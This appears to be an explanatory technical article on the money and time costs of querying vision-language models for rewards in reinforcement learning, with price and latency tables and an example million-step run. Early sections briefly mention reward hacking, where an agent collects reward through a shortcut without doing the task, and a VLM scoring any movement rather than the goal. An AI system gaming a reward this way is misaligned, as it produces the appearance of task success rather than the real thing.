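# Cost and latency of querying large vision-language models for rewards in reinforcement learning

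## Using a vision-language model to reward a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a number called the reward measures how well it is doing, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward later. In a board game the rules determine the reward, but a robot learning to fold a towel has no such rules. Since about 2023, researchers have supplied the reward using vision-language models, which are trained on images and text. The model judges a picture of what the robot did against a sentence describing the goal. These judgments are now good enough to train real robots, but they cost money and take time, and an agent needs a great many of them.

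### The loop

In each turn of the loop, the agent's policy, a neural network, takes in the current observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and outputs an action. The environment, which may be a simulator or the physical world, carries out the action and returns the next observation. A reward function turns that observation into a number, and the learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. One action and the observation that follows it make up an environment step. An episode is one attempt at the task, from reset to success, failure or time limit.

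The algorithm maximises the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward at the end of an episode can therefore still influence the actions that led to it, but the longer the episode, the harder it is for the algorithm to work out which actions contributed to the reward.

### Goals that are easy to see and hard to code

A programmer can write some reward functions in a line or two, such as the score in a video game or the forward speed of a walking robot. Rewards are harder to write for tasks that people judge by eye. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of folding cloth, where the code would have to track many individual points on the cloth, and the points that matter change from one fold to the next. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023), a Google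 DeepMind paper, gives the example of building a house in a simulated world, where it is difficult to express "this is a house" in code even with access to every variable in the simulator. On a real robot, those variables aren't available, so the reward has to be based on what the sensors detect.

Hand-written rewards can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, warn of reward hacking, where the agent finds a shortcut that collects reward without doing the task. A milder problem occurred in a simulated task of sweeping a cube into a hole, where the benchmark's own reward function rewards grasping the cube even though the task does not require it. Wang and colleagues trained one agent on comparisons computed from that function and another on comparisons from a vision-language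 model whose only description of the task was "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole". The second agent did better, and they suspect the grasping term is why.

A person could score each attempt instead, but would have to stay with the robot for the whole run. A model that reads a one-sentence goal is attractive because users can change the task by rewriting that sentence. Wang and colleagues used a single prompt template for all seven of their tasks and inserted the goal for each.

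### Embedding models and models that answer in text

The early work used CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, whose training places matching pictures and captions close together in a shared space of vectors. CLIP is an embedding model: it generates no text. It maps the goal sentence to a vector g and the image to a vector o, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

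R = (g · o) / (|g| |o|)

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid on this score alone, with prompts as plain as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It learned five of eight poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position, with a 100% success rate as judged by a human rater. Standing on one leg and crossing the arms stayed at 0%. The successes were also rather fragile. Kneeling failed completely with three smaller CLIP models, and its success rate with the largest publicly available one was only 36% until the researchers gave the simulator more realistic colours and moved the camera.

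Baumli and colleagues turned the same kind of similarity into a yes-or-no reward. Their method compares the image with the goal sentence and a set of other goal sentences, converts the similarities into probabilities, and gives a reward of 1 if the probability of the right goal passes a threshold. Agents trained this way learned to find and lift objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. Larger reward models, from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards and produced better agents.

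Both of these 2023 papers call CLIP a vision-language model. Ghosh and colleagues reserve that term (VLM) for large models that take images and text and answer in text, which excludes embedding models such as CLIP. The narrower usage is convenient because the two kinds of model differ so much in speed. Ghosh and colleagues put the time to get a label from an embedding model at under 0.009 seconds and the time to query a VLM at about 5 seconds, more than 500 times as long. An embedding model can score every step of a training run and runs on the researcher's own hardware, whereas frontier models, the strongest VLMs of their time, are usually accessed through a paid interface.

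The embedding model is less accurate. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) plotted CLIP-style rewards along a perfect run of a button-pressing task and found that they fluctuated, sometimes dropping as the arm neared the button. When they mapped CLIP's vectors for images of five tasks from three camera positions, the images clustered by camera position rather than by task.

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and CLIP on 100 comparisons per task, asking which of two images was closer to the goal. On a drawer-opening task, the label accuracy, meaning the share of answers that agree with the true order, was 0.84 for Gemini and 0.07 for CLIP. Random guessing would score 0.5, so CLIP almost always ranked the images in the wrong order on that task. On the other nine tasks, CLIP scored between 0.47 and 0.67, and Gemini between 0.70 and 0.91.

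Agents trained on these signals show a similar gap. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trained a simulated arm to open a drawer. Its final success rate was 0% with rewards from the embedding model BLIP-2, 33.9% with a VLM comparing randomly chosen pairs of images, and 86.4% with their full method, which chooses the pairs and starts the policy off on a rough reward written in code. Embedding rewards did better in the tests by Chen and colleagues, where agents trained on CLIP's score opened the drawer in a third of trials, counting only the best checkpoint of each run.

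VLMs are biased toward judging that the robot succeeded. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, with the instruction "unfold the shirt", and asked for a reward at each timestep. The model wrote a short program that scored how much the picture changed between frames, which rewards any movement. In their method, the VLM instead describes the video before it sees the instruction, then compares the description with the goal. Using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the method came first on all three benchmarks they tried, ahead of models trained specifically on robot data. They still list latency and token cost among its limitations.

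### Four kinds of answer about one drawer

A VLM can report its judgment in several forms. Suppose the goal is "open the drawer" and the robot has pulled it halfway out.

| Form of answer | What the VLM receives | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Success label | An image or clip of the attempt | 0 (not done) |
| Score or rating | A video of the episode and a rubric from 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Progress estimate | One image, or several frames in order | About 0.5 |
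| Preference label | This image and one of the drawer still shut | This one is closer to the goal |

The rubric in the second row comes from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026). A 1 means no change that matters for the goal, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement still unmet, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. A rating can be used as the reward or as a training label. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a VLM rates the agent's behaviour and a separate reward function learns to reproduce the ratings.

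With preference labels, unlike the other forms, the VLM may abstain by answering that it cannot tell two similar images apart. An abstention costs as much as any other answer but gives no label. A preference also shows only which image is better, so researchers must convert it into a reward. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares the current image with an earlier one and assigns a reward of +1 or −1. More often, researchers train a small network on many preferences to output rewards.

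Researchers have not settled which form of answer works best. Wang and colleagues found that preferences worked better than raw scores between 0 and 1 on all their tasks. On drawer opening, the network they trained on raw scores output zero throughout, probably because the VLM had scored most images as 0. But those tests used early-2024 models, and graded answers have done well since. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that agents learned faster from a trained model's progress scores than from its success labels. On a real robot arm, their 1-to-5 ratings raised the success rate for drawer opening from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a human gave the reward. In the *Large Reward Models* experiments, progress estimates also outperformed completion labels and comparisons.

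Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* that VLMs are not good at putting a precise number on progress and are better suited to yes-or-no questions. Their agents beat agents trained on several progress-scoring models, including RoboReward, on all 12 simulated tasks. But their agents also receive a bonus at every step for resembling a generated video of success, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking yes-or-no questions. Their agents also start from scratch, whereas Lee and colleagues were improving policies that had already learned from demonstrations. The wording and context of the question may matter about as much as its form. On a tap-closing task, the VLM's success labels were right 42% of the time without a reference picture of the finished task and 100% with one.

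### When the reward has to arrive

How late a reward can arrive depends on the learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm uses data that the current policy has just collected for one round of updates, then discards it. The usual example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Wu and colleagues use with their Large Reward Models. PPO computes the ratio of each recorded action's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the old one, and limits how much that ratio can change the policy, so it constantly needs fresh data. Each round of updates cannot start until the rewards arrive, so a slow VLM delays the updates and every step after them.

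Off-policy algorithms can more easily handle rewards that arrive late or change. Soft actor-critic (SAC), for instance, stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them many times. Rocamonde and colleagues ran CLIP on batches of stored images at regular intervals. Wang and colleagues recomputed the reward of every step in the buffer whenever their reward network improved.

### A million judgments

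The cost estimates use an example training run of 1,000,000 environment steps, in 2,000 episodes of 500 steps each. This is a realistic length for a simulated arm learning from scratch, and about as long as the SPEAR runs. Improving a real robot's existing policy can take far fewer steps. Lee and colleagues used 6,000 per task.

If a VLM judges every step, the example run needs 1,000,000 reward queries. A reward query is one judgment, which may take more than one call to the model. Wang and colleagues, for example, ask the model for a written comparison of two images, then make a second call for the label. Doing this at every step would take 2,000,000 calls. The provider charges for each call, and each call takes time.

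There are four main ways to reduce the cost of querying a VLM for rewards. The simplest is to query it only every few steps, or once at the end of the episode. Another is to train a small network, called a learned reward model, on the VLM's labels. Once trained on enough of them, it can score every step with little compute. If the labels are preferences, a selection rule can send the VLM only the pairs of images that it is likely to tell apart and that the network would learn from. Finally, a smaller open model, whose weights anyone can download and run, can replace the frontier model. Researchers often combine these methods. In SPEAR, an open model labels selected pairs, and a learned reward model scores the steps.

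## What a reward query costs in money

Providers charge for VLMs by the token, the unit in which a model reads and writes. A token of text is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and the model turns images into tokens too. Input and output have separate prices, so the queries in a training run cost

cost = N × [(I + T) × p_in + O × p_out]

Here N is the number of queries, I and T are the numbers of image and text tokens sent with each query, and O is the number of tokens in the model's reply. The prices of one input token and one output token are p_in and p_out. If a query takes several calls, the part in square brackets is a sum over the calls.

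O is the easiest term to underestimate. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and providers bill that reasoning as output even when the customer sees only the final answer. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a single output price for "response and reasoning". Customers can usually reduce the reasoning, but they can't always turn it off. The effort settings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* range from "low" to "max" and don't include "none".

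### From pixels to tokens

Claude models cut an image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and count one token per square. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, an image of width w and height h therefore takes

I = ⌈w/28⌉ × ⌈h/28⌉

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 200 × 200 image comes to 8 × 8 = 64 tokens and a 1000 × 1000 image to 36 × 36 = 1,296. The count grows with the area, so doubling the width and height roughly quadruples it. There is a ceiling: recent Claude models shrink any image that would take more than 4,784 tokens.

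OpenAI divides an image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies the number of squares by 1.2, so a 1024 × 1024 image takes 1,229 tokens. It documents this rule for GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-5.6 models, and the estimates below assume that it also applies to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheap GPT-6 Luna. Google charges a flat 258 tokens per image in its Live API, a service for real-time conversation. The estimates use that figure for Google's other models too, so the Google estimates are the least certain.

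### Prices in late 2026

The table lists one frontier model and one cheap model from each provider. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's price list, except for GPT-6 Luna's, which OpenAI lists separately.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Date of price | Tokens for a 512 × 512 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 1 December 2026 | 361 |
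| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 21 November 2026 | 308 (assumed) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 | From 1 December 2026 | 258 (assumed) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 1 December 2026 | 361 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | Autumn 2026 | 308 (assumed) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | 30 November 2026 | 258 (assumed) |

At Anthropic and OpenAI the frontier model costs 80 times as much per token as the cheap one. Models priced in between include Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, which each cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Gemini 4 Neon, which costs $3 and $15.

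These prices change quickly. Gemini 4 Carbon cost half as much until the end of November, and the introductory price of Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles on 1 January 2027. Prices per token are also not directly comparable across models, because models split text into tokens differently. Anthropic estimates that its models since Claude 4.7 split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its earlier ones.

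### The example run in dollars

For the example run, suppose each query is a single call with one 512 × 512 image. The image takes 361 tokens by Anthropic's rule, and a prompt of about a hundred words brings the input to about 500 tokens. A short answer takes 10 output tokens, and a reasoned answer takes 500, including any hidden reasoning. The frontier price is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the cheap price is $0.10 and $0.50, and no discounts apply.

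| Queries | How often the VLM judges | Frontier, short answer | Frontier, reasoned answer | Cheap tier, short answer | Cheap tier, reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Every step | $4,400 | $24,000 | $55 | $300 |
| 100,000 | Every 10th step | $440 | $2,400 | $5.50 | $30 |
| 10,000 | Every 100th step | $44 | $240 | $0.55 | $3 |
| 2,000 | Once per episode | $8.80 | $48 | $0.11 | $0.60 |

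Google's models fall between the extremes. Getting a reasoned answer at every step would cost about $11,600 with Gemini 4 Carbon and about $850 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The 500-token answer length is a guess, and the frontier model's cost depends heavily on it. Output tokens account for $20,000 of the $24,000 that a million reasoned answers cost. Each further 100 tokens of reasoning per answer adds $4,000 to the frontier model's total and $50 to the cheap model's, so a frontier model that reasons for 2,000 tokens per answer would cost $84,000. For models whose reasoning the customer can't switch off, the short-answer columns give a lower bound.

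### What raises the bill

A preference label needs two images. The second image adds 361 tokens, which raises the cost of a million short frontier-model answers from $4,400 to about $7,300. With reasoned answers, the cost rises only 12%, to about $26,900, because output already made up most of it. If the VLM abstains on a fifth of the pairs, each usable label costs 25% more.

The two-call method that Wang and colleagues use costs even more. Their second prompt repeats the questions from the first and includes the model's written comparison, so the customer pays for that comparison twice, first as output and then as input. If the comparison is 500 tokens long and the second prompt is 700, the second call adds $6,000 per million queries, for a total of about $33,000. Wang and colleagues used the same VLM for both calls for simplicity, but they point out that a text-only language model could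 handle the second, which needs no images. Using a cheap-tier model for the second call would cut its cost from $6,000 to $75.

Judging a clip instead of a single image multiplies the image cost by the number of frames. If the VLM judges each episode once from 16 frames instead of one, the 2,000 short answers cost about $95 at the frontier price, up from $8.80, and about $1.20 at the cheap one. Sending all 500 frames of each episode in a single request, which is within Anthropic's limit of 600 images for its long-context models, would cost about $2,900 over the run. That is less than judging the same frames one at a time, because the prompt and answer are billed once per episode instead of 500 times, but it gives only one judgment per episode. Long prompts can also cost more per token. Claude Haiku 5.5's price per token is five times as high once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, or about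 80 frames of 1000 × 1000 pixels.

These costs are for a single training run. Reinforcement learning results vary with the random seed, the number that fixes a run's chance events, so papers repeat each experiment over several seeds and tasks. Eight tasks with five seeds each make 40 runs. Querying a frontier model with reasoning at every step of those runs would cost $960,000, compared with $12,000 on the cheap tier. These totals exclude debugging and tuning runs, which can easily outnumber the runs in the paper.

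### What lowers it

The simplest way to save money is to shrink the images. A 1920 × 1080 camera frame takes 2,691 tokens on a recent Claude model, and sending such frames unchanged would raise the cost of a million short frontier answers from $4,400 to about $23,000. GPT-6 Astra also keeps images of that size at full resolution unless the customer chooses a lower setting. Using 200 × 200 images would lower the cost to about $2,000, but Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes on images smaller than 200 pixels, and a small gap between a gripper and a handle could disappear at sizes well above that. For reasoned answers, there is little reason to take that risk, because going from 512 to 200 pixels saves only about 10%.

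Prompt caching gives a discount on input that the provider has recently processed. Reading a token from the cache costs $0.20 per million on Claude Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal price, and $0.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra. But the images in a reward query are usually new, so the discount applies only to the fixed text. In the example run, that text accounts for about $1,100 of the cost of a million frontier queries, which is the most that caching could save. Caching matters much more for prompts with a long rubric, worked examples or reference pictures of the finished task. A fixed opening of 3,000 tokens would add $24,000 to a million queries at the full frontier price and about $600 from the cache. The run has to query steadily to benefit, because Anthropic's standard cache expires after five minutes, and keeping it for an hour costs more.

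All three providers also offer half-price batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and waits longer for the answers. Anthropic lets customers combine batch processing with caching. OpenAI discounts background requests by 30% for an answer within two hours and by 40% for one within eight.

That works well for a fixed set of stored images. A researcher with 100,000 of them could have a frontier model label them with reasoning for $1,200 instead of $2,400, and would only have to wait once. It suits an agent in training less well, because the next images depend on what the agent learned from the last labels. If a training run needs 20 rounds of labels and each round takes the full eight hours, the waiting alone comes to 160 hours, nearly a week. Conversely, Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 produces output up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price.

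### Quotas, budgets and falling prices

Cost and quotas have both limited the research. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4V, OpenAI's early vision model, on one task and capped it at 500 queries because of their quota. Money was probably not the obstacle in that case. A 2025 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Vision*, lists the 2024 model GPT-4 Turbo at $10 per million input tokens, and at that price the input for 500 comparisons would have cost about $3.

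Providers still set quotas. Anthropic has three standard tiers of limits and asks customers who need more to contact its sales team. OpenAI counts image tokens towards a limit on tokens per minute. A per-minute limit mostly slows a run down, but a run can end early if it uses up a fixed allowance.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a VLM as the labeller on only some of their tasks because API charges made it expensive to query. Whether cost would still be a limit depends on the model. An experiment with eight tasks, five seeds per task and 10,000 reasoned comparisons per run would need 400,000 comparisons. At late-2026 prices, these would cost about $10,800 on a frontier model and $134 on the cheap tier. The frontier price would be a real constraint for a university group, but the cheap-tier price is less than many groups would spend on computing for the same experiments.

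Prices have fallen most sharply for the cheapest models. In 2024, OpenAI's small model, GPT-4o mini, cost $0.15 per million input tokens, but a 512 × 512 image at high detail counted as 8,500 tokens, so a million such images cost $1,275. On GPT-6 Luna they cost about $31, assuming it follows OpenAI's current rule for counting image tokens. Much of that fall is recent. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that the price of GPT-5.6 Luna was cut by roughly 80% in July 2026, to $0.20 per million input tokens. GPT-6 Luna, its successor, costs half that.

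Prices for frontier models have barely changed by comparison. A million 512 × 512 images cost about $2,550 as input to GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 and would cost about $2,460 on GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model is far more capable, so the same money buys better judgments, though not many more of them. With the lower price of the prompt text included, the input for a million queries is about $360 cheaper than in 2024. Reasoning easily cancels that saving, since nine extra output tokens per answer are enough to use it up.

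A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. Under30CEO's *Gemini API Pricing* cites benchmark runs by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote about 62,000 tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra wrote about 27,000. At standard prices, Argon cost $3.98 per task and Astra cost $3.26, although Argon's price per token was less than half of Astra's. Those tasks are much longer than a reward judgment, so the figures are weak evidence of how long a VLM would reason when judging a reward from an image.

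For a single run, money is no longer much of a reason to query a cheap model less often, provided its labels are accurate enough, but it still is for a frontier model that reasons. Anyone planning a run with such a frontier model can first measure the length of its answers with 200 trial queries, which would cost about $5 at the frontier price assumed here.

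## How waiting for answers slows training

If a training program sends a million reward queries one at a time and each answer takes 5 seconds, the run spends 58 days waiting. The training itself can be far quicker. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained a simulated car for a million steps in 1.7 hours when no model was scoring its images. A program can avoid most of the waiting, though not most of the bill, without making fewer queries. It can send many queries at once and keep training while the answers are on their way.

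### Where the time goes

A query spends time on the network, in a queue at the server, in the model's processing of the prompt and images, and in the generation of the answer. Microsoft combines everything that happens before the answer starts into one term in its formula for Azure OpenAI, its hosted version of OpenAI's models:

total time = time to first token + (time between tokens × tokens generated)

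Generating the answer usually takes the longest. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it generates an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* gives the rule of thumb that halving the output may halve the delay, whereas halving the prompt may save only 1–5%, unless the prompt is very large, as with documents or images. A clip of many frames could be large enough to count, but a single 512 × 512 image, at a few hundred tokens, probably isn't. Anthropic's *Reducing latency* recommends shortening both the prompt and the output, and choosing a faster model such as Claude Haiku 5.5.

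The same open model can be fast or slow depending on how much it writes. Wu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL for their Large Reward Models and timed them on one NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada graphics card. The version that gives a progress score took 0.36 seconds, and the one that gives a success label took 0.34. The third version, which compares two images and writes a short physical comparison before its answer, took 7.1 seconds on average. The extra image accounts for little of that time. When Chen and colleagues gave pairs of images to four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a one-digit answer, the models took 0.20 to 0.38 seconds on an older card, the RTX 3090.

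Tetteh and Fleming avoided generating text altogether. They asked Qwen2-VL-7B yes-or-no questions and used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its next word. Two such questions about one frame took 0.11 seconds on an NVIDIA A100.

Whether written reasoning is worth the wait depends on the model. Chen and colleagues repeated their label-accuracy tests with several prompts. Averaged over the ten tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a label accuracy of 0.79 whether it answered with a single digit or described and compared the images first. The descriptions raised the accuracy of OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano from 0.56 to 0.68 and that of the open model MiniCPM-o 2.6 from 0.57 to 0.67, but slightly lowered that of Phi-3.5 Vision. All four models are now old, but the test is cheap to repeat on a current one and could show that most of the delay is unnecessary.

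### Published times per query

The 5-second figure comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who queried Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. They followed Wang and colleagues' two-call method, so the 5 seconds may cover two calls. They also say their embedding model is more than 1,000 times faster, but their own figures support a smaller speedup.

For a 2026 frontier model, the delay depends mostly on how long it reasons. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's API took 3.1 seconds to begin its visible answer at the lowest effort setting, 5.9 at the default, 36.7 at "high" and 200 at "max". The model then produced 45 to 49 tokens per second. If it reasons at the same speed, the delay at "high" corresponds to as many as 1,800 tokens of hidden reasoning, more than three times the 500 used in the cost estimates. These are general measurements, and a question about a drawer may need less reasoning.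 OpenAI has since replaced the model with GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model and hardware | Answer | Time per query | A million queries, one at a time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, A100 | Similarity scores | 0.007 s | 2 hours | Tetteh and Fleming |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, RTX 3090 | Similarity score | 0.03 s | 8 hours | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, A100 | Two yes-or-no probabilities | 0.11 s | 31 hours | Tetteh and Fleming |
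| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RTX 3090 | One digit, comparing two images | 0.25 s | 2.9 days | Chen and colleagues |
| Large Reward Model (8B), RTX 6000 Ada | Progress score | 0.36 s | 4.2 days | Wu and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort, API | Start of the visible answer | 3.1 s | 36 days | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, API | Preference label | About 5 s | 58 days | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Large Reward Model (8B), RTX 6000 Ada | Written comparison, then preference label | 7.1 s | 82 days | Wu and colleagues |
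| GPT-6 Astra, high effort, API | Start of the visible answer | 36.7 s | 425 days | Artificial Analysis |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of a model's speed on one's own hardware. In tests by Chen and colleagues, InternVL2.5-8B took 1.17 seconds, more than four times as long as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although the two are almost the same size. Gemma 3 12B took 10.4 seconds to return a single digit. Its weights need about 24.4 GB at two bytes per parameter, slightly more than the RTX 3090's 24 GB of memory, so part of the model probably had to run from the computer's slower main memory.

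Small differences in the time per query add up over a training run. Wu and colleagues trained for about 768,000 steps and queried the reward model every 10 steps, or 76,800 times. Sent one at a time, these queries would take 7.7 hours with progress scores and more than six days with written comparisons.

### Sending many queries at once

To keep up with a simulator, a program needs

requests in flight = queries per second × delay in seconds

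A simulator that runs 100 steps per second, with a query at every step and a 5-second delay, needs 100 × 5 = 500 requests open at once to maintain that speed. The example run would then finish in about 2.8 hours instead of 58 days, for the same price. With GPT-6 Astra at high effort, the simulator would need 3,670 open requests.

Queries can run in parallel because the policy chooses its next action from the observation alone, so the simulator can keep running while answers are pending. The learning algorithm needs the answers only when it updates the policy. Tetteh and Fleming collect 20,000 steps between rounds of updates, so a million steps take 50 rounds. If the VLM takes 5 seconds to answer and there is no limit on parallel requests, each round would wait about 5 seconds for the last answers, adding about four minutes to the whole run. With at most 100 requests at a time, the 20,000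 queries in each round would take at least 1,000 seconds, and the whole run would take at least nearly 14 hours.

Those figures were calculated as if every answer took the same time, but a round of PPO has to wait for its slowest answer. The written comparisons that Wu and colleagues timed took 7.1 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 seconds, so among thousands of answers some would take much longer than average. A program can set a time limit and treat late answers as abstentions, but those answers still cost money.

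Rate limits are the more serious obstacle with a paid API. At 500 input tokens per query, 100 queries per second come to 6,000 requests and 3 million input tokens per minute. If an account allowed only 1 million tokens per minute, the example run would take at least 8.3 hours, no matter how many requests the program kept open.

A model on the researcher's own hardware has no quota, but each graphics card can process a limited number of queries per second. Processing queries in batches raises that number but usually makes each query take longer. When queries arrive faster than the cards can process them, they wait in a queue, and the only remedies are more cards, shorter answers or a smaller model.

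### Training while the labels arrive

Labelling can also be asynchronous, so that training doesn't wait for the newest labels. One process trains the agent while another sends images to the VLM and stores the answers as they arrive. At 100 steps per second and a 5-second delay, each label arrives 500 steps late, which is the length of one episode in the example run.

Off-policy algorithms can partly correct for late labels by recomputing the rewards in the replay buffer, as Wang and colleagues do. The agent still chose its actions under the old reward while waiting for the labels, so it may have explored the wrong things. But a lag of one episode is short compared with the 2,000 episodes of the example run.

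Chen and colleagues label 50 pairs of images for every 1,000 environment steps. If each label took 5 seconds and the program stopped to request them one at a time, it would wait 250 seconds for each set of 50, or about 69 hours over a million steps. An asynchronous program running at 100 steps per second could keep up without pausing if it had just 25 requests in flight at a time.

PPO can't correct a batch afterwards, so it must either wait for the labels or use a reward model trained on older ones.

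*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) describes ONI, a system that trains an agent without waiting for a language model's answers. ONI uses an asynchronous version of PPO to train the agent on NetHack, a dungeon game that reports events in short text messages. The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labels these messages as helpful or unhelpful for making progress. It takes only text as input, so ONI's labelling speed is only a rough guide to how fast a VLM could label images.

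ONI runs 480 copies of the game at once. When an unlabeled message appears, the program adds it to a list. The language model, running on a separate machine, always labels the newest message on the list and stores the label in a table. In the simplest version, the reward for a message is its label, or zero if the label has not arrived yet. Another version trains a small classifier on the labels, so it can also reward messages that the language model has not labeled.

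PPO alone ran at about 32,000 steps per second on one A100. Adding labelling slowed it only slightly, to 30,000, or to 26,000 when it was also training the classifier. A full run of 2 billion steps took 19 to 20 hours. During the run, the language model, on its own A100, labelled about 810,000 messages, or one for roughly every 2,500 steps. At that rate of 11 or 12 labels per second, labelling every step would have taken more than five years.

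The agents learned well from so few labels. Zheng and colleagues compared ONI with Motif, an earlier method that labels a large collection of messages before training and needs a billion extra game steps to gather them. The classifier version of ONI matched Motif on three of four tasks and did somewhat worse on the fourth. This is good evidence that late labels need not do much harm, though the two methods differ in more than when the labels arrive.

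When Zheng and colleagues used four V100 cards for the language model instead of one, they got about twice as many labels but no significant improvement on the two tasks they tested. When they discarded 99% of the labels, performance dropped sharply with the lookup table but stayed about the same with the classifier.

The lookup table would probably be useless for a robot's camera images, because two frames are almost never identical. NetHack repeats many of its messages, so one label can reward thousands of steps. An image-based version of ONI would have to rely on a learned reward model from the start. In a very fast simulator, even a small model can slow training if it has to run at every step. When Zheng and colleagues tried a small network that turns each message into a vector, the speed on a V100 fell from 28,000 steps per second to 1,400, even with stored vectors for repeated messages.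 Without them, the system ran about 100 times slower.

### The time it takes to draw the images

Many simulated agents learn from positions and joint angles, without images. If a model computes rewards from images, the simulator has to render them, which can take longer than scoring them with an embedding model.

Tetteh and Fleming trained simulated cars to reach their goals while avoiding collisions, with and without image scores from the embedding model CLIP. On one suite, Bullet Safety-Gym, scoring every fourth step lengthened a million-step run from 1.7 hours to 7.7, about 4.5 times as long. None of the slowdown came from generating text, because CLIP only produces embeddings.

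CLIP accounted for only about half an hour of the six extra hours. Tetteh and Fleming do not report rendering and scoring times separately, but they timed CLIP at 7 to 9 milliseconds per image, and each run used 250,000 images. Policy updates took about as long as before, so the remaining time, more than five hours or nearly 80 milliseconds per frame, went mostly to rendering the frames and preparing them for CLIP. The estimate is rough because the runs used a mixture of graphics cards.

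The slowdown was much smaller on the other suites. It was 24–34% on MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and 6.5% on a Formula One track with CLIP scoring every fourth step. Scoring every step on that track raised it to 20–22%. The slowdown was smaller partly because the racing simulator is slow even without scoring, taking about 19 hours for a million steps. It may also be because only the Bullet runs went from rendering nothing to rendering images.

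Rendering also limits how much time a learned reward model can save. If the model scores an image at every step, the simulator has to draw a million frames, even if few of them go to the VLM. At nearly 80 milliseconds each, that would take about 21 hours. Timing the simulator with rendering on and no VLM attached is worthwhile before choosing a method.

### Physical robots

A physical robot can't run faster than real time, so a delay that would greatly slow training in a simulator may hardly matter on a robot. If the robot takes one step per second, a 5-second answer arrives five steps late, and the program can keep up with five requests in flight. At 10 steps per second, it needs 50. Lee and colleagues used 6,000 steps per task, which would take 100 minutes at one step per second. If the program sent each query as soon as the step happened, the last answer would arrive about 5 seconds after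 the robot stopped.

After each attempt, someone has to put the object the robot was handling, such as a towel or cube, back in place. A VLM can judge the attempt during this reset, so waiting for its answer delays the robot only if the answer takes longer than the reset.

A vision-language model can also judge attempts after the robot has finished collecting data. Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts at each of four real-world tasks, scored up to 10 frames from each attempt, and then trained the policy to imitate the better attempts. At 0.36 seconds per frame, scoring 600 frames for a task takes less than four minutes. Success at opening a drawer rose from 47% to 62%. This method doesn't use reinforcement learning with a reward at each step, but it makes even a 30-second answer tolerable. At that speed, scoring 600 frames would take five hours one at a time, or 15 minutes with 20 requests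 running at once.

Delay still matters when the robot has to act on the judgment immediately, for example to stop before a collision. The simulated racing car in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments takes a control step every 40 milliseconds. Qwen2-VL took almost three times that long to score a frame, even without generating any text.

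## Asking every few steps or only at the end of an episode

A program can query the VLM at every tenth step and reuse each answer until the next query, or it can query once at the end of each episode. In the example run, the first method cuts the number of queries from 1,000,000 to 100,000, and the second cuts it to 2,000. Both methods give the agent less information about which of its actions were good, so it may need more steps to learn the same task.

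### Holding each answer for several steps

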